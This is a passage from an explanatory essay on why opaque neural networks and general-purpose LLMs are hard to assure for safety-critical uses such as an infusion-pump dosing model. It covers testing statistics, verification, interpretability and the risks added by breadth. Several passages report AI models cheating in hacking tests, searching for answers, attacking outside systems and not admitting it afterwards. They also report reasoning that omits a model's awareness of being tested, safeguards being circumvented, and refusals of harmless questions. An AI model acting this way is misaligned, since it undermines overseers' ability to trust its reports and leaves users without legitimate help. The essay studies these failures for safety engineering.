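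The labelled flights now serve as an incomplete specification. If no altimeter failed on any of those flights, the data doesn't show what the alarm should do when one fails. The network will still produce an output, based on whatever pattern fitted the other examples. It may also have learned a pattern that held only in the recordings. For example, if every recorded gear-up approach was fast, the network might classify a slow one as safe.

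Engineers cannot trace requirements through a neural network at all. In the three-line rule, an engineer can point to the 500-foot limit. Training spreads the network's behaviour over thousands of weights, none of which carries out a particular requirement. The forgotten maintenance line stood out because it was the only line without a requirement, but no weight in a network has one, so none stands out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

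Coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy to achieve. The program that runs a simple network does the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so a single test can exercise nearly all of its code. A neuron is one of the small sums inside the network, and in a common design it passes on a positive result and otherwise outputs zero. Testers can instead measure whether every neuron has switched on and off at least once, which resembles testing both outcomes of every decision. But a tester knows what `gear_up` means and can check it against the requirement, whereas nobody knows what neuron 212 is supposed to do. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that even for ordinary code, exercising the structure shows little unless someone compares the behaviour with the requirements. A handful of tests might also switch every neuron both ways yet cover very few of the possible on-off patterns,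 of which a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Some of the old methods still apply. Reviewers can examine the recordings and the labels, and testers can run the network on flights not used in its training and count its mistakes. This gives an error rate for flights like those in the test, although testing alone cannot establish the very low rates that aviation requires. The error rate gives no reason to believe that the network makes no dangerous mistakes, so p in the formula stays low or unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers cannot rely mainly on avoiding faults in machine-learning components and have to plan for them. This difficulty is one reason aviation regulators are working on separate rules for machine learning.

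### Repeatable, predictable and understood

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) treats always giving the same output for the same input as a minimum condition for safety-critical use. LLMs often fail this condition, which is partly why Cummings objects to them. This is one of the easier problems to fix, but fixing it achieves less than one might hope.

A trained network is a fixed function whose weights stay the same unless someone retrains it. An LLM's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the software around the network makes random choices. The network calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, perhaps 60% for "five" and 40% for "six", and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely one, this source of variation disappears.

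A smaller source of variation remains because computers round numbers. With four digits of precision, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds up to 1,001. Companies that run LLMs process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost tied, they can determine which one the model produces, and every later word depends on that choice. A patient's dose could in principle depend on how busy the server was. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had a related problem when judging claims about what networks would output. They made their verdicts repeatable by fixing the software version and the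 hardware platform. An operator can do the same, though the system will run somewhat more slowly.

Suppose the hospital from the first section does all this, and its pump model now gives the same dose whenever it reads the same chart. Investigators can then replay an accident. But the next patient's chart is new to the model. A weight of 71 kg instead of 70, or the same blood results in a different order, might leave the dose unchanged or halve it, and engineers can't tell which from the model's repeatability. Randomness also doesn't always prevent prediction. Physicists can predict very accurately how many atoms in a lump of uranium will decay in the next hour, even though they can't predict which ones.

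Engineers can read a program without being able to predict everything it will do. Meteorologists know the equations in their forecasting programs, yet they have to run a program to find out what it will forecast. The Therac-25's software was readable, but its behaviour was still unexpected because it depended on how fast the operator typed. Reading software can, however, settle many cases at once. Anyone who reads the alarm rule knows that the alarm stays silent at every height above 500 feet while the altimeter works. Rerunning a repeatable neural network, however many times, doesn't give that kind of knowledge.

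Carchidi quotes two safety researchers, Eric Marsden and Véronique Steyer, who argue that conventional assurance fails for large networks because they are opaque, nondeterministic and able to learn from new data. Operators can switch off the randomness and freeze the weights, but they have no comparable way to remove the opacity.

### What verifiers can prove

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically how a small network will behave, even though they can't read its weights. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In an experimental version, 45 small networks replaced a very large table of precomputed advice. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can specify exactly what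 a network must never do, such as advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer. In 2017 researchers proved that networks in the set had properties of this kind.

A verifier, the program that looks for such proofs, works with ranges instead of single inputs. For heights between 300 and 400 feet, it calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could have, and carries these limits through the network to the output. If the worst possible output is acceptable, the property holds for every height in the range.

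The limits become too loose, however. Suppose two neurons both output the height, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but from the ranges alone the verifier can conclude only that it lies between −100 and 100. The verifier can split the height range into 300–350 and 350–400 feet, which narrows the limits to −50 and 50, and it can keep splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. It can also split on whether a neuron is on or off, but then the number of cases may double with every neuron. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026, combines much tighter limits with clever splitting.

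Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all. These are some of the networks that teams tried to verify in 2026:

| Network's task | Parameters (mostly weights) | Input numbers that can vary |
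|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Generating camera images of a car ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

These sizes show what the field is attempting more than what it has achieved, since a verifier that runs out of time on a problem has proved nothing. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generator is large, but only five numbers can vary, so the verifier has much less to search.

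The properties being proved are narrow. A typical one for image classifiers is local robustness, which means that changing a given photograph by less than a set amount never alters its label. A proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies, so each new photograph needs its own proof. Other properties concern whether a controller keeps a machine stable. The 2026 contest added versions of ACAS Xu that test whether an output only rises or only falls as an input grows, and others that compare networks with each other.

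Verifiers can be wrong as well. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, which can put a result very close to the limit on either side of it.

AI is speeding up this work too. Two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to create vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, in about two months. Still, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem, as the organisers had the year before. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16.

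Better verifiers may close that gap, but engineers would still have to specify the property to prove. They can express "another aircraft is straight ahead and closing" as a definite range of five numbers, but no doctor could write down in advance every chart for which "this dose is wrong for this patient" is true. Some researchers hope to prove AI systems safe against a mathematical model of the world, an approach called "Guaranteed Safe AI" that Bloomfield and Rushby regard as speculative. The hospital could specify a simpler property, such as that the model never sets a rate above a fixed maximum. But engineers could enforce that maximum with a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the pump, which they could check in an afternoon.

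### Looking inside large models

Interpretability researchers study how trained networks produce their outputs. If they succeeded completely, engineers could do something close to tracing. The engineers would look up which parts of the pump model respond to a patient's kidney function and check that these parts lower the dose when they should.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up that ambition in favour of solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of networks, broken down into parts that people can interpret. This has proved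 difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal. It cites steady progress in isolating simple circuits that faithfully reproduce a network's behaviour, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what the network is actually doing. That is a good reason to continue the research, but a hospital cannot use the results until they cover the model it wants to buy.

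Researchers have made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an LLM together. One turns a snapshot of the internal activity, a long list of numbers, into an English description. The other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the snapshot. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

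Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, but if the hospital filed this text as the explanation of each dose, it could leave out something that affected the dose. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where its internal activity represented the situation as a test and its written output did not mention this. Engineers have the same problem with the comments that programmers write beside their code, and they check the code because the comments may be wrong.

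Written reasoning is better evidence than a comment when the model can't solve the problem without it, because then the text is part of the calculation. If the model writes down the wrong body weight and uses it, a pharmacist can see the mistake. But models are becoming less dependent on the text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

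For assurance, these tools are currently more like a good test than like tracing. They can reveal a fault but can't show that there are none. Anthropic already builds monitors on the methods that turn activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An engineer who needs a complete account of how a model works today has to choose one small enough to read.

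### Opaque things that people already trust

People rely on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works, and no one can trace a pilot's decision to individual brain cells. Requiring that kind of understanding would rule out much of medicine and aviation. This objection to the requirement is sound as far as it goes, and the question is then what evidence people use instead.

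The evidence for a drug comes mainly from controlled trials, in which researchers give the drug to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest. The results apply to later patients because every tablet contains the same molecule and doctors prescribe it for the same illness in similar doses. Regulators collect reports of side effects after the trials, since a trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a harm that affects one in 100,000. Patients accept much higher risks from a drug that treats a serious illness than passengers accept from an autopilot.

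The pump model could go through a trial like this if the supplier froze its weights and the hospital used it for only one drug and one group of patients. The hospital would then have decent evidence for that use, however opaque the model was. Each new version would need fresh evidence, much as a new molecule does, and LLM developers often replace their models within months. A trial on adults with high blood pressure would also show little about the model's doses for premature babies. The comparison with drugs therefore supports the case for a narrow, frozen dosing model much more than for a general-purpose one.

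Examiners can infer a lot about a person from a few tests because they have long experience of how human skills go together. A pilot who lands well in a crosswind at three airports can almost certainly do it at a fourth. Examiners have much less experience with LLMs, which can answer a specialist's question correctly and then get wrong something a student would know. Organisations also trust people less than the objection assumes. HSE's usual figure for an operator is one failure in ten, and airlines put two pilots in the cockpit and support them with checklists, warnings and air traffic controllers.

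Some older software is opaque simply because the company using it never received the source code or any record of how the supplier developed it. Engineers call it "software of uncertain pedigree", and they have used it in critical systems for years. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the methods for doing so very similar to the ones they recommend for AI. Engineers assume that the opaque part may do anything, restrict what it can affect, and base their argument for safety on the simpler parts around it. For the pump, they would spend most of their effort on the few lines of code that enforce the maximum rate, and would have to show that a wrong rate below that maximum cannot seriously hurt the patient before someone notices.

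## Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

When engineers cannot read a model, they have to get most of their evidence about it from trials. Suppose the hospital runs its pump model on the charts of 300 past patients, and its pharmacists find nothing wrong with any of the doses. A model that gets one dose in 200 wrong would still have a 22% chance of passing this test. The same arithmetic gives how many error-free trials are needed to support a claimed failure rate.

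### The zero-failure rule

Let r be the probability that the model fails in a single trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − r, and if the trials are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than r, the hospital needs so many trials that a model with that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

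For small r, (1 − r)ⁿ is very close to e^(−rn), so n must be at least ln 20 ÷ r, or about 3/r. For 99% confidence, the 5% becomes 1%, and n must be at least ln 100 ÷ r, or about 4.6/r. The rule also works for hours of operation if failures are equally likely in every hour. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses it to calculate how much failure-free operation each safety integrity level requires.

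| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Time for 95% if each trial lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 460 | 12.5 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Showing that a failure rate is below r with 95% confidence takes about 3/r tests without a failure, so the hospital's 300 error-free charts support a claim no stronger than one failure in 100. If one test failed, the total needed would rise to about 4.7/r, provided nobody changed the model in response.

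The 95% confidence level means a model that fails more often than claimed would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular model meets the claim also depends on what the engineers knew before testing it.

### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this kind of reasoning to the strictest requirements. They considered a system whose probability of failure must not exceed one in a billion over a 10-hour mission. A system that only just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10 copies at once, about as many as a project can usually afford, would shorten the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies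 would shorten it to 114 years.

If testers stop at the first failure and set the test to reject only 5% of good systems, they would accept a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Waiting for three failures gives a much more reliable result but would take 342 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. Having several teams write the program separately does not help either, because engineers would need just as long to show that the versions rarely fail together.

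Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two of Rushby's co-authors in the previous section, reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. They asked how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep running without failure. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after T failure-free hours the probability of another t failure-free hours is T/(T + t). After one failure-free year, a system has a 50% chance of running another year without failure, and a 90% chance of running about 40 more days without failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), Littlewood concludes more generally that to be highly confident a system will run for a long time without failure, we must first have seen it run without failure for much longer.

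Both arguments allow that software could be this reliable. Littlewood separates the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system goes into use. Fly-by-wire airliners turned out to be very safe, but the proof came from millions of flights with passengers on board. The committee behind an earlier version of DO-178C looked for a way to estimate the failure rate of finished software, found none it could trust, and left such estimates out of the standard. Littlewood objects that good development practice is necessary but nobody has shown it is sufficient.

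### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Engineers typically test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again. The failure rate usually falls each time, but extrapolating this trend cannot prove that the program will reach a very low target rate.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a NASA experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. They generously assumed that this trend would continue, in which case the program would meet their one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

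Littlewood explains that the returns from testing diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving faults that are harder to find and less worth finding. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. In a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

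A fix can also introduce a new fault, and past data provide no upper limit on how serious that fault might be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a program as new after any fix and restarting the count of failure-free trials from zero. This advice applies even more strongly to neural networks, because retraining a network or changing its instructions can alter answers that were right before.

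### "Proven in use"

Suppliers often offer an operating history in place of a test. IEC 61508 allows such "proven in use" arguments, and Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical one, in which a company wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has records of 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than three times what the zero-failure rule requires at 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood think such arguments generally fail, because the rule holds only under strict conditions. Future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, someone must have noticed every failure, the chance of failure must stay constant, and no run may affect the next.

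"The same" here means identical. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the records but occasionally occurs in a new plant, the software will occasionally fail there, however long it has run without failing before. Hidden dependencies also cause unexpected failures. One developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

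The lower the claimed failure rate, the more a mismatch between the trials and actual use matters. Suppose one chart in 1,000 at a new hospital is of a kind the trials never included. At worst, the model fails on all of these, which adds one in 1,000 to its failure rate. That would barely change a rate of one in 100, but it would make a rate of one in a million about 1,000 times as high.

It is harder to show that test inputs match those in real use for general-purpose AI, because people choose it for tasks whose inputs vary widely. A temperature controller reads a few numbers, and engineers can measure how often each value occurs. The pump model reads free text, and a second hospital may use other abbreviations, treat more children or paste in scanned letters.

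The trials also have to be independent. The pump model might revise one patient's dose 1,440 times a day, but the patient's chart barely changes from one minute to the next, so a day without failures is closer to one independent trial than to 1,440.

Ladkin and Littlewood restrict the rule to programs that always give the same output for the same input, but it also works for an LLM whose output varies, if every trial uses a newly drawn chart and a fresh random choice. Trying a prompt once or twice is not enough to show that it is safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful answers at every randomness setting, including a failure rate of about 5.5% at the lowest. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt may show no failures in a few tries and still fail later. If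 a prompt fails 5% of the time, three tries will all look fine about 86% of the time.

### Who knows the right answer

Testers can apply the zero-failure rule only if they can recognise a failure. A short program can check the output of a wheels-up alarm. Checking doses is harder because two experienced pharmacists may disagree. The patient receives only one of the doses, so nobody finds out what the other would have done.

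Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine the same difficulty for a monitor that can overrule a driverless car. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the log does not show whether the car needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. They also found that when failure logs do not separate missed dangers from false alarms, even analysts who try to use them cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

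Testers of LLM applications can use another LLM to check the outputs. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing such applications, does this, and its evaluation examines how accurate these judges are. If a judge misses one failure in ten at random, testers can compensate by running about 11% more trials. A judge that shares a blind spot with the model is a much worse problem, because it passes that kind of error every time and no number of trials will reveal it. Judges can also reject good answers. A judge that wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000 will produce about 3,000 false alarms in a test of 3 million, each of which a person has to examine.

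When an assessor doubts the trials, a long record without failures can even reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident before testing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also suspects that the trials are not independent, the confidence they can safely claim rises at first and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands should eventually fail, so if it never does, the assessor has more reason to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checker misses failures. This decline does not occur if the assessor has good reason to think the system may contain no faults at all, but that is hard to argue for a large neural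 network.

### When the model or the prompt changes

Engineers can often show that an update to ordinary software affects only one part of the program, but retraining a neural network can change every weight.

Rewording the prompt changes the model's input in every later trial, even though the weights stay the same. If the supplier adds "be cautious with elderly patients" to the pump model's standing instructions, the text before every chart in the hospital's test changes, and any of the doses might change too, including those for children. Under the zero-failure rule, this is a new system. Keeping the prompt but switching to a newer model also creates a new system, and a supplier that rents its LLM from another company may not control when that happens.

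In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much old evidence an assessor could keep when operating conditions change. In their example, a driverless car with a clean winter record must now operate in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand clean winter trials then replace only about 120 summer trials, and each additional winter trial adds less.

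The car's software stayed the same in that example, and figures on difficult driving conditions supported the 90%. The paper leaves software updates to future work. After an update to the pump model, the hospital would need a comparable reason to believe the new version is no worse. Higher benchmark scores are a weak reason, because a model can improve on average while getting worse for premature babies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a driverless car needs some road testing for each version of its software, even when developers can model the general trend.

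### What testing can establish

Testing works much better for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli recalculated the wait for a first failure, with the same one-in-a-billion requirement, for systems that receive inputs less often. They assumed that testers could run each input in a tenth of a second:

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time on one copy |
|---|---|
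| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They considered these figures optimistic, since slower systems usually need more time per input and someone has to check each answer. But the figures are for testing a single copy. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, testing the hourly system would take about 12 days.

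*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes how Ashmore's team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a control algorithm already in service. The team ran 320 cases a second on one processor core and checked every answer automatically. To claim with 99% confidence that software fails at most once in a million demands, testers need 4.6 million tests without a failure, which would take about four hours at that speed. If the claim were instead at most one failure in a million hours of continuous operation, the same rule would require 4.6 million hours without a failure, or about 525 years.

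Many safety functions also have modest targets. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has a simpler hard-wired system as a backup. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts decided that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, which was enough once engineers had re-examined the rest of the plant's safety case. Supporting the original claim at 99% confidence requires 46,000 demands without a failure, and supporting the weaker one requires 4,600. Littlewood reports that engineers carried out a test on this scale after the plant had its licence.

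Even a rough estimate of a program's failure rate can improve a design. Ashmore imagines a system in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up, alongside a separate component. The mechanical part fails one time in 100, and the separate component fails one time in 100,000. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will work on the separate component. But if tests support a failure rate of only one in 100 for the program, the program and the mechanical part could fail together one time in 10,000, so the engineers should improve that pair first.

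Computers can test LLMs quickly by running many copies in parallel, with no hardware at risk. If each answer takes five seconds, 1,000 copies can work through 3 million charts in about four hours. The hospital will run out of real charts with known correct answers long before it runs out of computing time. It could have another LLM write more charts, and testing on these may well expose faults. But a test that finds no faults on invented patients supports a claim about real patients only if the two groups are alike.

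Regulators can also approve a system in stages. An airliner might make 1,000 test flights before approval, far too few to support a claim about the 100 million flights its type may eventually make. Rushby and colleagues point out that the first approval need only cover, say, six months with a small fleet. If those flights go well, they help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. The first passengers bear more of the uncertainty, and the method depends on the aircraft staying the same. If a developer replaces its LLM every few months, a hospital using it would have to start again at about the time the first stage ended.

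### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers learned before the trials, but Bayesian statistics can include it. Engineers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and each trial without a failure shifts probability towards the lower rates. When failures are very rare, however, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

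Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the assessor states how confident they are that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. If all the trials are clean, the worst prior places every good system exactly at g and every bad one just above r, the rate the assessor wants to claim, where it is hardest to detect. After n clean trials:

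odds that the claim is true = odds before the trials × e^(n(r − g))

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90% confident starts at 9 to 1, so the trials only have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the trials have to multiply them by 171. Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death, while the 90% confident assessor needs 69 million and the 10% confident assessor needs 476 million. For a robot that inspects offshore rigs, with a target of one failure in 1,000 miles, the 90% confident assessor needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure rule.

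This reduction in testing is justified only if there are good reasons for the initial confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists detailed analysis of the code, a careful development process and long successful use elsewhere as reasons. An opaque model allows little detailed analysis, and frequent updates weaken the evidence from past use. Zhao and colleagues would base the confidence mainly on simpler safety devices around the model, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. The method also cannot support a claim better than g, however many trials pass without failure.

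### Two jobs at the same pump

Suppose the hospital first uses an LLM only to copy each patient's weight from the chart into the pump's order form. Testing is enough for this job. Nurses and the pump's own limits catch most serious errors, so the hospital will accept one wrong weight in 1,000 and wants 99% confidence that the error rate is no higher. To show this, the model must copy 4,600 charts without an error, drawn at random from recent admissions at that hospital. Each chart has a right answer, and two clerks working separately can look these up in about two working weeks. At five seconds a chart, one copy of the model finishes in less than seven hours. When the supplier updates the model, the hospital can repeat the test overnight with the same charts, as long as the supplier has never seen them and nobody has adjusted the model to fit them.

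Suppose the model sets the dose every minute, and analysts decide that this function must meet SIL 3, or at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. For 95% confidence, the hospital needs 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 1,000 pumps almost three and a half years. It cannot save time by replaying old charts, because they show only how patients responded to the doses they received, not how the model's doses would have changed their later blood pressure and test results. It could let the model propose doses while pharmacists set the real ones, but someone would have to judge 1.8 billion proposals, and the supplier would replace the model several times before the test ended.

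Conservative Bayesian inference could cut the 30 million hours to about 7.5 million, or ten months on the same pumps. But the hospital would have to be 90% confident before the first trial that the model fails dangerously no more than once in a billion hours. It has no grounds for that confidence when nobody can interpret how the model works.

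## What breadth adds to the risk

Opacity does not come from breadth. The neural-network version of the wheels-up alarm is opaque, although it reads only four numbers and can only sound an alarm or stay silent. Suppose the hospital used a narrow dosing network that sets the rate of one drug from twelve measurements, such as weight, blood pressure and kidney function. Nobody could trace how it reached a dose either, and the hospital would need as many clean trials as for the LLM to show that it rarely fails. The differences between this network and the LLM in the supplier's offer show what generality adds. The LLM can do thousands of other jobs, its developer built it without the pump in mind, and it is already in use in many other places.

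### No fixed task to analyse

Engineers find hazards by asking how a system could fail at its task. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires in its images and sends alerts to the ground. The network could contribute to harm by missing a fire or by reporting one that does not exist. Engineers derived numerical requirements from these two hazards. The system must detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures, place each within 200 metres of its true position, and warn the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It must raise no more false alarms than the average for an existing service, which is 52 a month. Although the network is opaque, anyone with records of real fires can check whether it meets these requirements.

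Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its developers created without explicitly considering the system it would become part of, so analysts have no starting point. They often use guide words such as "omission", "too much" and "other than" to think of ways a system could go wrong, but for an LLM on its own they can't specify what there would be too much of. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same difficulty with a much simpler product, a flat electric motor for cars. Because one car might have a motor on every wheel and another only at the rear, analysing the motor for all possible arrangements was harder than analysing it in one actual car.

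The hospital can restore a fixed task by letting only a number pass from the model to the pump. The guide words then work again. The model might give no rate when the patient needs one, a rate that is too high, or a rate meant for another drug. The narrow network has the same hazards, so the LLM's breadth adds none.

Breadth does add to the possible causes of a wrong dose. Engineers can go through the narrow network's twelve inputs and ask what happens if each is missing, wrong or out of date. They can't do the same for the LLM, because it reads the whole chart, any sentence in the chart might affect the dose, and nobody can list all such sentences. They could include a note about a relative's medication or a remark that yesterday's rate "should have been doubled".

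The task may also change. If the supplier's software has a chat window, nurses will eventually ask it how to dilute some other drug, and the LLM will answer. No one has analysed that use, which would not have been possible with the narrow network.

### Abilities the job does not need

Reviewers of ordinary software remove code that serves no requirement. A routine that had no purpose after lift-off caused the loss of the first Ariane 5. Nobody can remove unneeded abilities from an LLM in this way, because it uses the same weights to read charts as to write programs and stories. Developers can train a model not to use an ability, but this works imperfectly. McDermid and colleagues mention tests in which people got round such safeguards in tens of percent of attempts.

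Models sometimes use abilities that their task forbids. The AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed this when it tested models' hacking skills by having them search a computer system for hidden text. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, some models searched for the answers online, and some attacked systems outside the test, including the one they were running on.

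Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to find out what they had done. They did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, although AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

Developers have since replaced these models, and AISI attributes the cheating largely to training methods, "not just raw capability", so later models could be better or worse. The tests also included attacking computers as part of the task, so the cheating rates are a poor guide to hospital work. A dosing model that can only read the chart and send a number to the pump cannot search the web. The danger grows as the model is given more access. If it can also edit the chart, it could change the target range to match a patient's blood pressure instead of treating the patient.

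An unneeded ability can also stop the model from working. Developers train public chatbots, unlike the narrow network, to refuse dangerous requests, and the chatbots sometimes refuse harmless ones too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models simple, harmless questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts. These refusals were concentrated in a few groups of similar questions. A dosing model that refused in the same way would probably fail the same kind of patient repeatedly, perhaps those whose charts mention a poisoning.

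### A developer who has never seen the ward

McDermid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety work. "Upstream" work examines the model itself, before anyone has decided what to use it for. Developers test its general abilities, hire experts to look for weaknesses, and ask whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. "Downstream" work examines a particular product in a particular place, as safety engineers have done since the 1950s. They start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace it back to possible causes.

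The setting determines who can get hurt and how. In a care home, a humanoid robot works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers would limit the force it can use on them. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Testing at the robot's manufacturer could not show which protection a buyer needs.

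The hospital is in a similar position. The LLM's developer may have tested thoroughly whether the model explains how to make nerve gas, but the hospital needs to know whether it confuses micrograms with milligrams. The hospital also needs to know how its own staff work. Habli and colleagues cite a study of drug infusions in intensive care, where nurses should officially have a written prescription before they start. In emergencies, they sometimes start on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. Software designed from the official procedure would stop them from running the pump in those emergencies.

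Buying parts from distant suppliers is not new, and a narrow network might also come from one. A valve maker knows that the valve will control a flow, and can write a data sheet stating what pressures it withstands and how often it sticks. The maker of a narrow dosing network at least knows that the network will set doses. An LLM developer cannot write a data sheet for every use of the model. The hospital cannot write one either, because it would need to see details of the design that the developer usually keeps private.

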